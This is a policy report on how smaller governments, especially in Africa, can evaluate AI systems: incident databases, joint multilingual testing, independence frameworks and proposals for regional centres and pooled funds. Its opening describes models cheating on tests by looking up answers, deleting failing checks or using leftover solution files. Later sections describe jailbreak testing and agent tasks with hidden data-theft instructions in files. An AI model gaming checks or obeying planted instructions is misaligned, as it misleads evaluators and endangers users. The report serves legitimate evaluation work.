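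Models can also inflate an ability score by cheating. The Network gives examples such as looking up benchmark answers online, deleting a check that fails, or finding a solution file the testers left behind. Testers can switch off internet access when the task does not need it and use another AI model to search the transcripts for cheating, as long as people check a sample of its findings. A government that receives only a total score cannot check for cheating, so it should ask for the transcripts, or at least a statement of who read them and what they found.

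### Incident records

Incident records start from real events, so they cover what tests miss. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software to find and classify news reports. It separates incidents, in which an AI system contributed to harm, from hazards, in which it could plausibly have done so. The MIT AI Incident Tracker takes most of its material from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports that people submit and editors review. The tracker uses an AI model to sort the incidents by type of risk and severity of harm.

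These records are free, and an official can use them to prepare questions for a supplier. If the databases contain several cases of medical chatbots that invented drug doses, the ministry should test for invented doses. They are much less useful for estimating how often something happens, because an event must pass several hurdles before it appears. Somebody has to notice that AI was involved, a journalist or another person has to write about it, and the database has to find the report. If N incidents occur and the chances of passing these hurdles are a, b and c, the expected number of entries is

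N × a × b × c

Suppose two hypothetical countries each have 200 incidents. In the first, the chances are 50%, 40% and 80%, which gives 32 entries. In the second, which has fewer technology reporters and little news in English, they are 25%, 20% and 10%, which gives one entry. Someone who compared the totals would wrongly conclude that AI was 32 times safer in the second country.

Language affects the last hurdle most directly, because both collections have relied heavily on English-language reports. A mobile-money scam reported on Kinyarwanda-language radio in Rwanda may never appear in either. Translation software would help with newspapers, but not with a complaint a health worker makes by phone or a welfare error a family mistakes for an ordinary refusal. Overlap between the databases can also mislead, because two entries may come from the same article.

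Records based on news also miss incidents that companies keep private. A monitor that scanned every newspaper would have had no entry for the Medicare portal break-in until OpenAI disclosed it.

A small government can fill part of this gap cheaply by keeping its own incident record. For each incident, the coordinator would note the date, the product and version, the language, what the system did, who was harmed and what evidence exists. The ministry could require suppliers to report incidents as a condition of purchase and give clinics a phone number to report theirs. It could then remove patients' details and send a short English summary to the public databases, where a ministry in Tanzania or Peru might find it.

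## Joint testing by national institutes, and who controls it

Even with free software and shared questions, each government still has to run its own tests. In a joint testing exercise, several national institutes plan one evaluation, run it on the same models and compare results. The International Network has published three such exercises, which are the best public evidence on how governments divide this work and what a smaller member gains from it.

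The US Departments of Commerce and State launched the Network in San Francisco on 20 November 2024, according to BABL AI's *Global Collaboration on AI Safety Launched with Inaugural Convening in San Francisco*. Kenya is the only African country among its ten members. The members met in San Diego in December 2025 and changed the Network's name and mandate, CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* reported. Britain then became its coordinator, DSIT announced.

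A member can take part before its institute opens. Australia's opened only in 2026, but Australians contributed to both exercises published in 2025. For the first, the government borrowed researchers from bodies such as Data61, part of the national science agency, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

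### What the institutes tested

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders | United States, Britain, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, Britain | Singapore, Britain |
| Subject | Maths, reading, general knowledge | Safeguards; hacking ability | Agents: fraud and data leaks; hacking ability |
| Models | Llama-3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 27B | Two unnamed agents for each subject |
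| Languages | 14, in one of three tests | 10 | 9, for fraud and data leaks |
| Scoring of open answers | None needed | One AI judge, checked by people | Two AI judges, checked by people |

The pilot of November 2024 was mainly a trial of procedures. The three leading institutes ran Llama-3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on public benchmarks and met weekly to compare results, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. On GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems, Singapore's institute first got 89.9% and the American institute 96.4%, although both had shown the model the same eight worked examples. The teams exchanged code and logs and traced the gap to differences in how their programs extracted the answer from the model's text and how much text they let it write. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

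Debugging could not remove the differences between the institutes' scores for the same model on a reading test, because the teams had made different choices. The American team spent longer improving its instructions to the model and got a score of 82.7, compared with 77.5 for Singapore and 73.3 for Britain. Anyone comparing two models using scores from two institutes could have mistaken a nine-point difference between testers for a difference between models.

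In its second exercise, the Network tested the safeguards of two open-weight models with up to 699 prompts per language, covering jailbreaks, privacy, intellectual property, and violent and non-violent crime (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*). On average, one model gave acceptable responses 85.1% of the time and the other 73.7%. The paper does not identify which model received which score, so readers cannot use the figures to choose between them.

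Scores in other languages were within about 10 to 15 points of those in English. Protection against jailbreaks was weakest, with only about half the responses acceptable in Japanese, Korean and Swahili for at least one model. In Swahili, the two models differed by up to 31 points in the same category.

The AI judge disagreed with native speakers on more than 5% of responses in six of the ten languages. In most of these cases, the model had given a warning and then helped anyway. In one prompt, the user asked whether they could run a DNA test on a lock of hair belonging to a named man. The model explained what the test requires and suggested talking to a lawyer. The judge accepted this answer because it was factual and contained a warning, but the human reviewer rejected it because it helped the user.

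Local reviewers also found faults in the questions. The Canadian team pointed out that a prompt meant to test for copyright violation involved T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016, so a model that helped would have done nothing wrong there.

In a separate strand, Britain ran Mistral Large on two sets of cybersecurity tests, one of them from France, and collected more than 130,000 responses. The members had agreed to use Inspect and the same prompts from the start. This saved time they might otherwise have spent reconciling their results, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025).

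### Testing agents, and scoring them

The third and largest exercise, described in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), had agents use simulated tools to carry out 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were plainly criminal, such as finding a fake passport. In others, an honest user asked for something harmless, but a file contained hidden instructions to steal data, or the request was so vague that the agent could leak it. An agent passed if it refused the criminal tasks and either completed the harmless ones safely or asked for clarification.

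The larger, closed model passed 46% of the tasks on average across languages, and the smaller, open-weight model passed 23%. These low rates partly reflect the agents' limited ability to complete tasks. Even in English, about 30% of the harmless tasks ended in a failed execution, which could count against an agent even if it had caused no harm. With 156 tasks and one run, the margin of error on the 46% figure is about 8 points.

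Lack of skill could also make an agent look safer. The Canadian team found that agents working in Farsi often started a harmful task but could not use the tools well enough to finish it. The team expects models to become less safe in Farsi as their Farsi improves.

Judging an agent is harder than judging a single answer because the judge has to follow a series of actions. In one task the agent had to move money from stolen accounts to a personal one, and the two AI judges classified the request as harmless. Depending on the language, the better judge disagreed with people on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other on 23% to 41%. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili across most categories. On fraud tasks, the better judge disagreed with people 10% of the time in French and 27% in Hindi.

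A high disagreement rate does not reveal how wrong the final score is. Suppose the judge passes a share a of the tasks that people fail, and fails a share b that people pass, with both shares measured against all tasks. Then

disagreement = a + b

error in the pass rate = a − b

If a judge wrongly passes 30% of tasks and wrongly fails 6%, it disagrees with people on 36% of tasks and overstates the pass rate by 24 points. If both figures are 18%, the disagreement is the same but the pass rate is correct because the errors cancel out. The judges in this exercise were mostly too lenient, so their errors would not usually have cancelled out. A Kenyan official should therefore distrust a Kiswahili safety score that no Kiswahili speaker has checked.

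In the cybersecurity strand, the British, Australian and EU teams gave two other agents ten attempts at each task. Their uncertainty about the success rate stopped shrinking after about five attempts, which is useful for a team on a small budget. The agents also ran into faults in the test environment, such as missing files, on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. Seah and colleagues found in their statistical analysis that a higher randomness setting hurt the agent they call Model E, but in their closing advice they say it hurt Model F.

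The results are now too old to guide a purchase, since every model the Network named came out in 2024. Some of the practical advice is also out of date. Doubling the agents' token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million added almost no successes in 2025, but Claude Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million in 2026. A team that copied the 2025 limit could badly underestimate a current model's abilities.

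Adan and colleagues looked for a later exercise up to October 2026 and found none. The Network has instead turned to writing best-practice guidance, which its members discussed in Seoul in July 2026, as AISI reported.

### Who ran the models

Adan and colleagues used the three exercise reports to record what each member did. The table shows each institute's main role, although the pilot report names only the leaders. "Contributed" means that an institute helped with translation, review, design or analysis but is not recorded as having run a model.

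| Institute | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore, Britain | Led | Led | Led |
| United States | Led | Contributed | Did not take part |
| Japan | Not documented | Led | Contributed |
| Australia | Not documented | Ran models | Ran models |
| France, South Korea, EU AI Office | Not documented | Contributed | Ran models |
| Canada, Kenya | Not documented | Contributed | Contributed |

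According to their records, the institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the analysis tools. Singapore ran the multilingual tests in all ten languages on its Moonshot platform, wrote the guide for human reviewers and supplied the calculator that turned their marks into scores.

Kenya's part grew between the two exercises of 2025. In the first, Kenyan staff reviewed the Kiswahili responses and wrote the analysis of them. In the second, they also wrote ten tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, along with the tools for them, and helped analyse the cybersecurity results. France was the only other member outside the leadership to contribute new tasks. Kenya's ten tasks were then translated into every other language, which brought a local type of fraud into an international test. The Singaporean team that prepared the Hindi version replaced M-Pesa, Kenya's mobile-money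 service, with Airtel Money, which Indian users would recognise.

Four members outside the leadership contributed substantially to the design of the agent tests: Australia, France, Kenya and South Korea. Australia, France and South Korea also ran models, but there is no record that Kenya ran one in either exercise.

Canada's record does not fit poverty as an explanation. Canada translated and reviewed Cantonese and Farsi and wrote both analyses, but it also has no documented run of the models. Team size does not explain the pattern well either. Adan and colleagues estimate that the report on agents has nine Canadian authors, four Kenyan authors and four from the EU AI Office, and of these three groups only the EU office ran models.

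### Power, access, adequacy and independence

Adan and colleagues built the PAAI (power, access, adequacy and independence) framework to describe such arrangements. They split power into design authority and infrastructure authority, because an evaluator often has one without the other. They also divide design authority into two levels. A member with framework authority decides what counts as harm and how to score it, while a member with content authority supplies tasks or languages within rules that others set. The table applies the framework to Kenya's part in the agent exercise.

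| Dimension | Question | Kenya's position |
|---|---|---|
| Power over design | Who chooses the harms, tasks and scoring? | Wrote ten tasks, but did not set the scoring |
| Power over infrastructure | Who controls the compute, data, money and model access? | Singapore ran the tasks on its platform |
| Access | On what terms can the evaluator use these things, and for how long? | Through the exercise, with no documented renewal |
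| Adequacy | Is the test rigorous, and does it fit the place? | Local tasks, but unreliable AI judges in Kiswahili |
| Independence | Can the evaluator choose, run, publish and repeat the test? | Minimal |

They applied the same questions to their twelve African projects, which include Kenya's part in the two exercises. Three researchers coded each case separately and discussed their differences until they agreed.

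| What African participants controlled | Label | Projects | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most part of the design | Extractive collaboration | Kenya in the two exercises; a Barcelona ultrasound study; an American study of medical AI | None or minimal for Kenya; not assessed for the others |
| The design only | Dependent innovation | Uhura, AfroBench, IrokoBench; two desk studies that ran no models | Partial |
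| The design and at least some infrastructure | Constrained independence | Sunbird, SAfriSenti, Lelapa | High for the first two; partial for Lelapa |

The labels are blunt, and "extractive" is harsh for the agent exercise, because Kenya chose its own ten tasks and its staff became co-authors. A fourth label, "execution without design", applies to the EU AI Office, which ran cybersecurity tests that others had designed.

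Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, ran one of the two projects with high independence, a study of how much recorded speech a model needs before it can recognise Kinyarwanda and Kikuyu. Sunbird designed the study, trained and tested the models, and published them. A grant from the Hewlett Foundation paid for about 20 hours on high-end chips. That is about $50 at Hugging Face's assumed price of $2.50 per chip-hour, so the data and the people who knew how to use it were more valuable than the computing.

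The other is SAfriSenti, a project by South African universities to measure how well models detect sentiment in tweets. It covers more than 115,000 tweets in five Southern African languages. The team had no outside grant, used university computers and paid for some cloud services. Volunteers labelled the tweets, which kept the cost down but limited how far the project could grow.

AfroBench is much broader, with 64 African languages and 15 kinds of task. The research community Masakhane designed it but relied on limited credits from Google Cloud and OpenAI for computing. Masakhane's Uhura benchmark had even closer ties to OpenAI, which supplied its credits and employed several of its co-authors. Adan and colleagues rated both projects as partially independent because they published independently despite these ties.

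The Barcelona study suggests that hardware is not the main thing African evaluators lack. Researchers in Spain trained a model to interpret fetal ultrasound scans and adapted it to hospitals in Algeria, Egypt, Ghana, Malawi and Uganda, using scans from 120 patients. The adapted model performed very well. All of this ran on one consumer-grade graphics card, which the African hospitals could presumably have bought. Ten people from African institutions became co-authors for collecting the images, but the paper documents no African role in the design or analysis. Adan and colleagues attribute this to a lack of expertise, institutional capacity and authority to evaluate.

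They also compared the projects with AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations that the AI Evaluator Forum published in 2025. AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for an evaluation to count as independent:

- The evaluators can put any questions they like to the model, and ideally can examine its internals.
- They have enough compute to explore and to revise their tests.
- They have enough time to do the work thoroughly.
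- They control the scope, the methods and the presentation of results.

Eight of the twelve projects ran an evaluation with an African evaluator, but none documented all of these conditions. Adan and colleagues concede that few academic evaluations anywhere would. Sunbird and SAfriSenti came closest and mainly lacked money, while Uhura and AfroBench had no assurance that their access would last. A grant could directly help the first two, but Uhura and AfroBench need different terms from the companies that supply them.

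### Does access without control create dependency?

Adan and colleagues conclude from these cases that access without control "can reproduce dependency". An evaluator who receives credits or a place in someone else's exercise may do more work and still be unable to decide what to test next. They add that short-term project funding cannot sustain an evaluator who has to keep testing new models, and that local evaluators need to help write the rules because the rules define what counts as harm.

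Adan and colleagues' evidence for their main conclusion is thinner than it looks, partly because of how they define their terms. An evaluator has infrastructure authority if no provider can withdraw its resources at will. Their codebook rates independence as "partial" when a team controls its design and publications but depends on infrastructure that somebody can withdraw. They admit that these definitions build in part of the link between infrastructure authority and independence. They say the cases also show that design authority alone never raised independence above partial, but the codebook's rating rule makes any other result impossible.

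The conclusion would be more convincing with evidence that dependency had changed somebody's findings, such as a provider cutting off credits after an unfavourable result or a team dropping a test for fear of losing them. Adan and colleagues report no such case among the twelve. Self-censorship rarely leaves a public record, though, so their study of documents could have missed it.

Exercise reports may also be incomplete, describing the leaders' work in detail but leaving out a run that a smaller member did on its own. Sources disagree about who led the agent exercise. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) lists Japan as a leader, while Seah and colleagues list only Singapore and Britain. If the Australian account is right, Japan led the exercise with no record of running a model, and is an exception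 to the rule that leaders run the models.

The weak scoring in Kiswahili also may not show who holds power. Adan and colleagues observe that the judges in the agent exercise did worst in the languages of participants who had little control over the judges, but they do not claim that one caused the other. In the previous exercise, the judge disagreed with people most often in Japanese, at 18.9%, although Japan was one of the leaders. Kiswahili was not among the six languages with disagreement rates above 5%. The amount of training data in each language, the judge's abilities and the reviewers' strictness could all matter more than who ran the platform.

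The documents cannot show whether members chose their roles. Canada may have preferred to spend its staff time on Farsi and let Singapore run the joint testing, and Kenya may have had a similar preference. Adan and colleagues plan to interview participants, which should help settle this.

### The case for dividing the work

The pilot strongly supports letting one institute run the tests. Three capable teams ran the same model on the same maths problems and at first got scores more than six points apart. With nine teams, the Network might have spent months looking for differences in settings. Singapore ran every language on one platform, which at least ruled out the possibility that a difference between Kiswahili and French came from two engineers reading the output differently.

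An institute can run a model on Kiswahili prompts without staff who know the language, but it needs them to judge the responses. A member with few specialists may therefore contribute more by assigning them to work that other members cannot do. Kenya's ten fraud tasks probably added more to the agent exercise than a tenth set of runs would have.

Sharing the work does not always leave a member dependent, either. Adan and colleagues found no documented right for Kenya to repeat the multilingual exercise, but Kenya hardly needs one, because both models are open-weight and the Network put the test questions on Moonshot's public site. At two bytes per parameter, Gemma 2's 27 billion parameters take up 54 gigabytes, which fits on a single H100 chip. A Kenyan engineer could rent an H100 for a day for about $60.

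Members that ran models could pursue their own questions. French testers noticed that the judge's instructions asked it to identify the type of task, which the testers already knew. They wrote a simpler version and tried it on a model they hosted themselves. South Korea tested eleven randomness settings and compared smaller models with larger ones. Kenya had good reason to wonder why the judges did badly in Kiswahili, but it would have had to ask Singapore to run any experiment that might explain this.

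Running tests also teaches engineers how tests can go wrong. People found the faults in the pilot by comparing code and reading logs. Staff who only mark responses in a spreadsheet get little practice at this, and a national team needs that skill when it reads foreign results.

Running the models centrally is efficient for a single exercise, and a small member loses little by it. But if the same members run the models every year, the others may still depend on them after five exercises. Two exercises in one year are too few to show whether Kenya is becoming less dependent, though its move from reviewing answers to writing tasks is encouraging.

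### Giving smaller members more control

Adan and colleagues propose that every participant get direct access to the models and lead the testing for at least one type of harm, including the scoring. Participants should be free to publish separately and to keep using the data and tools they helped build. Governments and international bodies should fund permanent teams over several years, and developers should offer access for the same period.

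Direct access to models already on sale would be cheap. Kenya's share of the agent exercise was 156 tasks for each of two agents, or 312 attempts. *BABA-Bench* reports a cost of $1.44 per attempt for one inexpensive model, and at that rate Kenya's share would cost about $450 to run. If a reviewer needs ten minutes to follow each attempt, marking them takes 52 hours, but Kenya already did that work. Cost therefore seems unlikely to stop any member from running the tests in its own language. Developers decide who gets access to unreleased models, however, and the Network cannot promise it to anyone.

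Joint testing can also combine a central run with local ones. Singapore could run the tests in all nine languages for comparability, and each member could then repeat them in its own language with the same settings. If the two scores for a language differed by more than chance would explain, the engineers would know to look for a cause.

Leading a strand would give a country more control than access would. If Kenya led the work on mobile-money fraud, it would decide whether an agent that drafts a message asking for money back has helped a criminal. Every member would have to use Kenya's scoring rules for that strand to keep the results comparable. The Network would also have to check the AI judge in each language before relying on it, as Adan and colleagues recommend. However, leading takes staff time, and a team of four might have to give up its other testing for months.

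Freedom to publish is most useful if it includes the names of the models. The Network withheld the names in the agent exercise, presumably to keep attention on methods and avoid a quarrel with developers. A health ministry in Nairobi that wants to buy an agent cannot use the finding that "Model B" passed 23% of its tasks.

The Network can help least with funding, because it tests models and does not distribute grants. All twelve African projects relied on time-limited funds or credits. The access programmes they used do not renew automatically, and none of the commercial programmes discloses its rules on what researchers may publish. According to public information, Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate but no compute of its own.

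Kenya could expand its ten fraud tasks to 100 without waiting for a fourth exercise, and give three current models five attempts at each. At $1.44 an attempt, the 1,500 attempts would cost about $2,200, and perhaps several times that with the most expensive models. Kiswahili speakers could mark a random sample to correct the AI judge's scores. Kenya could then publish the results and name the models.

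## Regional testing centres, pooled funds and proposed international bodies

Kenya can expand its fraud tasks because it already has an institute and belongs to the International Network. Rwanda is not a member, and many governments like it would struggle to hire even a five-person team. If ten neighbouring states each hired such a team, they would need 50 people, including 30 evaluators or engineers. If they instead shared six specialists at a regional centre, and each kept a coordinator and an official in its capital, they would need 26 people.

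### Four proposals and what exists so far

Governments and the UN have proposed several ways to share testing or pay for the skills it requires, but most of the practical details are still missing.

| | Rwanda's offer | ASEAN AI Safety Network | South Africa's BRICS proposal | Global Fund for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | No funder named | Malaysia hosts the secretariat; no testing budget announced | No funder named | Voluntary donors: governments, philanthropies, perhaps companies |
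| Who obtains model access | Presumably Rwanda's National AI Agency; no developer named | Not announced | Not announced | Not part of the plan, though a grant could pay for accounts |
| Who chooses the tests | Not announced | Not announced | Not announced | Recipients propose projects; a steering committee guides decisions |
| Who sees the results | Not announced | Not announced | Not announced | The public sees reports on grants, not on models |
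| Announcement | Shared testing for Africa | Regional cooperation, training and research | Independent scientific evaluation | $1–3 billion for basic AI capacity |
| Working capacity reported so far | A national agency, but no shared service | National institutes, but no regional testing | None | None |

Rwanda's Prime Minister Nsengiyumva said at the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that the country's National AI Agency was ready to host shared testing and to help other African countries learn to evaluate advanced systems, KT Press reported. He said the AI debate was taking place in two rooms, one for the leading companies and one for rival governments, while the countries that will have to live with the results wait outside.

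A centre in Kigali could begin with commercial accounts and open-weight models, so it would not have to wait for a developer's permission. Testing in Kiswahili would be a sensible first project, because several East African states use the language and each would otherwise pay separately for much the same test questions.

Orembo prefers a safety institute under the African Union, because Africa's 54 countries differ too much in capacity for each to build its own. She also wants civil society groups involved, since they often see harm before officials record it. An African Union institute would give every member a formal say, but dozens of governments would have to agree on its rules first. Rwanda needs agreement only from the countries that want to use its centre, so it could start with three or four and hand control to the African Union later.

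The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) has made more progress on paper. Its leaders approved the ASEAN AI Safety Network on 26 October 2025, according to CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management*. MyDIGITAL's *MALAYSIA CHAMPIONS THE ASEAN AI SAFETY NETWORK* (2025), a Malaysian government agency statement, describes a body that will support two existing groups of officials with training, research and help in adopting AI safely. Malaysia confirmed in January 2026 that Kuala Lumpur would house the secretariat, as Free Malaysia Today's *Secretariat for Asean AI Safety Network to be based in KL* (2026) reported. Six months later the network still did not formally exist, though ASEAN's secretary-general promised in Shanghai that it would be formally established "within this year", according to ASEAN's *SG Remarks for WAIC High Level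 Dialogue on Global AI Governance* (2026).

The network could do all of these jobs without testing a model. The region's testers work for national governments, above all Singapore's, which led all three of the International Network's joint exercises. According to *Govt Launches AI Malaysia Berhad To Lead National AI Strategy, Replacing NAIO*, Malaysia announced its own institute in July 2026 to carry out safety assessments and red-teaming, and hopes it will make the country a regional hub. The network might help a member such as Laos most quickly by training Lao officials to run Singapore's tests with questions in Lao.

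On 13 September 2026, South Africa's president, Cyril Ramaphosa, proposed that BRICS set up an international body for the independent scientific evaluation of AI, according to ITWeb. He was speaking at a summit of the group of emerging economies, which includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. He also called for mandatory reporting of serious incidents, human control, safeguards that strengthen as AI becomes more capable, and investment in developing countries' own AI. He agreed with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI companies should face outside audits and government oversight, according to SAnews' *SA calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026).

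BRICS has far more market power than East Africa, but it would be harder to make its mechanism independent. China has frontier developers, so its government would help to oversee tests of Chinese companies. American developers would also hesitate to show unreleased models to a body that includes China and Russia. A good early test of the mechanism would be whether Brazilian, Indian and South African evaluators could publish an unfavourable report on a Chinese model without asking Beijing for permission.

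The Global Fund would pay for capacity in general. A UN advisory body recommended it in 2024, and Secretary-General António Guterres gave the details in the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025). The fund would start with $1 billion to $3 billion and spend two to four years bringing the least prepared countries up to a minimum level of skills, computing power, data and models. In New Delhi in February 2026, Guterres set the target at $3 billion, which he said was less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue (UN News, 2026). Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund* reported that he was still preparing his recommendations in July.

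Because the financing plan includes training for regulators and officials, a ministry could reasonably ask for an evaluation team in its grant application, even though the plan does not set up a testing programme. Giving each of 60 governments $500,000 a year for four years would cost $120 million, or 4% of the $3 billion target.

### What governments asked for in New Delhi and Geneva

At the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, several officials discussed testing in a session on international coordination, which Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026) summarised. Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, wanted practical testing tools in addition to frameworks. She compared the task to deciding how far other aircraft should stay behind an Airbus A380, which required extensive research into its wake. Malaysia's digital minister,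 Gobind Singh Deo, warned that standards without enforcement would be strong only "on paper". Sangbu Kim of the World Bank wanted to connect developing countries with AI companies' red teams.

These were statements by individual officials, and none committed the summit to a shared testing centre. Kim's idea would also leave much of the expertise with the companies. A developer's red team could teach a ministry a great deal about attacks on AI systems, but the ministry would still need someone else to assess that developer's products.

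Governments had another chance at the UN's Global Dialogue in Geneva in July. The organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Brookings reported that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The two priorities overlap, since a country needs trained people to tell whether an AI system is safe. But money for capacity-building can easily go to data centres and coding courses, which do little to help a ministry that has to assess whether a chatbot is safe.

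In the session on safety, governments from the global South mostly talked about power and capacity. Orembo recounts that a Pakistani delegate objected to a small group of countries and companies writing the safety standards, while South Africa asked for frameworks that reflect conditions in developing countries. Costa Rica's science minister said that when AI infrastructure is concentrated in a few places, so is the evidence about AI's risks. These positions support a shared centre only if its members can choose the tests. Running London's tests in more countries would produce more data but would not address the Pakistani objection.

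### Bargaining for access as a group

At the New Delhi session, the former American diplomat Eileen Donahoe said that middle powers could influence AI through "pooled resources" and "market leverage". By this argument, a company that can ignore Rwanda's demand for access to test its models might listen if twenty governments made the same demand and threatened to stop buying its products.

Suppose government i brings a company a profit of Vᵢ a year, and the company expects a share s of the group's total to disappear if it refuses access. If granting access costs C, the company has a commercial reason to agree when

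s × (V₁ + V₂ + … + Vₙ) > C

The company's cost of giving access, C, includes staff time, security and the risk that other groups will demand the same. In an invented example, access costs the company $5 million, and each of 20 governments is worth $1 million a year to it. One government can threaten to take away at most $1 million, so the company refuses. Together, the governments can threaten to take away $20 million. If the company expects half of them to carry out the threat, it should agree, because refusing would lose it $10 million. If it expects only a fifth to do so, it can refuse, because it would lose only $4 million.

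The threat is credible only if the governments have an acceptable alternative, such as a rival's product or an open-weight model. A health ministry whose clinics already depend on one chatbot can't easily stop using it. The group would have more influence before its members sign contracts, or if their contracts come up for renewal at about the same time.

The company might also try to break up the group. In the example where it expects half of the governments to carry out the threat, it could offer eleven of them a discount of $40,000 each to drop the demand. The discounts would cost $440,000 and the expected loss from the remaining nine would be $4.5 million, so refusing access would cost $4.94 million, slightly less than the $5 million cost of granting it. The governments could prevent this with a contract clause that gives every member any discount that one member receives. The discounts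 would then cost up to $800,000, which would bring the cost of refusing above $5 million.

The company's home government may also have a veto, since a developer cannot promise a group of foreign buyers something that Washington forbids. Participants in a Brookings discussion said that many countries in Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on technology supply chains, wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American models. The United States had held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5.

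The EU is the best evidence that pooling can work. Its members share one market, and the AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to models from companies that sell there. But few regional groups have a market of that size or a common authority that can impose fines. An African Union rule on market access would put a company's sales to private customers at risk as well as its sales to governments, which would give the union more leverage. But it would also hurt those customers if the company chose to leave.

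A small group would do better to ask for something cheap. If it wants a stable version of the model for two weeks, a high query limit and notice of changes, C might be only $500,000. Three governments from the example could then make the demand worth meeting, even if the company thought each had only a one-in-five chance of leaving. They could also offer reports from skilled Kiswahili speakers in return, which would be useful to a company that wants customers in Tanzania. The testers would share their findings but keep most of their questions private.

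### WHO prequalification of medicines

Many countries already rely on shared assessments of products they cannot fully check themselves. The World Health Organization (WHO) began its prequalification programme for medicines in 2001, at first mainly for HIV drugs. A manufacturer submits its data, WHO assessors review it, and inspectors visit the factory. If the medicine passes, WHO adds it to a public list. Some assessors come from regulators in developing countries and take the experience back to their agencies.

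National regulators can still make their own decisions. Under WHO's collaborative procedure, a manufacturer can let WHO share its full assessment, including confidential parts, with a country's regulator. This saves the regulator most of the work, and it aims to decide within 90 days, but it may still refuse the medicine.

Manufacturers take part because large buyers use the list. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which accepts prequalification as evidence of quality, has disbursed more than $65 billion since 2002 and works in over 100 countries, according to the United Nations. Unitaid, a health agency that has helped pay for prequalification, has raised over $2.5 billion since 2006 from a charge on airline tickets.

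A regional AI centre could copy the procedure for sharing confidential reports. A developer would submit a product, the centre would test it for common faults, and each member government would receive the full report and run its own local tests. The ministry in Kigali would then need to check only the product's Kinyarwanda and whether it follows the treatment guidelines. This would also address the complaint that governments using the products do not receive the full findings of the evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI.

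The analogy is weaker in other respects:

- **The product changes.** A manufacturer has to report significant changes to a prequalified medicine, and one batch of tablets should be much like the next. An AI developer may replace a model before a 90-day review is over. An AI certificate would have to apply to one version and expire when the developer changed it.
- **Testers lack an agreed pass mark.** Assessors can compare a generic HIV drug with the original, whose effects doctors know well. Nobody has a comparable standard for a safe medical chatbot.
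- **Local conditions matter more.** Heat can spoil a medicine, but the same tablet generally works in both Kigali and Hanoi. A chatbot may be good in Vietnamese and dangerous in Kinyarwanda.
- **No large buyer insists on the test.** Without an equivalent of the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, a developer gains little by submitting its model.

Governments have reason to combine shared assessment with joint bargaining. If twenty health ministries agreed to buy only chatbots that the regional centre had assessed, developers would have a commercial reason to submit them, and the ministries would not need a legal power to demand access.

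### The ozone fund

The Multilateral Fund of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, is closer to what small governments need for AI. Since 1991 it has helped developing countries replace chemicals that destroy ozone. Richer countries agreed to contribute $965 million for 2024–2026. A Global Fund for AI that spent $1 billion over three years would be about the same size.

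The Multilateral Fund spends some of its ozone money on small national offices in more than 140 countries, whose staff collect data, write rules and work with local industry. An AI fund could similarly support a coordinator and an official in each country, while a regional centre provided the specialists.

Developing countries also have control over the money. The fund's executive committee has seven members from developing countries and seven from developed ones. If they cannot reach a consensus, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes and a majority in each group, so neither group can outvote the other. The plan for the Global Fund for AI proposes a steering committee of donors, UN bodies and others, including representatives of the recipients, but does not set their shares of the votes. A committee with a donor majority might keep paying for data centres when the recipients wanted testers.

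Donors have less self-interest in funding local AI tests than in phasing out ozone-destroying chemicals. Norway gains when Kenya stops using those chemicals, because they harm people in Norway too, but it gains very little when Rwanda tests a chatbot in Kinyarwanda. Donors have a stronger interest in paying for incident reports or cybersecurity tests, because a weakness found in one country may also exist in theirs. A fund for local testing would rely more on generosity, or on regional members who share a language.

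The ozone fund's task was also easier to define. Negotiators could list the chemicals, count the factories and estimate the cost of converting them. A factory that has switched to a safer chemical does not need to be converted again. AI testers have to test again whenever a developer releases a new model, and nobody knows when that work will end.

### Competing American and Chinese institutions

On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), headquartered in Shanghai (Gokce, 2026, *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai*). President Xi Jinping presented it as China's answer to a call from the global South (Xinhua, 2026, *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*). Its founders want AI to be safe, fair and beneficial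 to everyone, but these aims leave open whether WAICO will do any testing.

Some participants in the Brookings discussion considered WAICO more for show than a real commitment, and said it had few African participants. The second point seems to conflict with Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries*, which lists ten African states among the signatories, including Kenya and South Africa, though the site is an unusual source for diplomatic news.

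If that list is right, Kenya belongs to both WAICO and the International Network. Kazakhstan signed the WAICO agreement and joined Pax Silica. Malaysia, also on the list, hosts the ASEAN network and in November 2026 called for closer cooperation between ASEAN and China on AI safeguards, according to The Star's *Malaysia calls for stronger Asean-China cooperation on AI governance, regulatory guardrails* (2026). These governments evidently see no need to choose a side yet.

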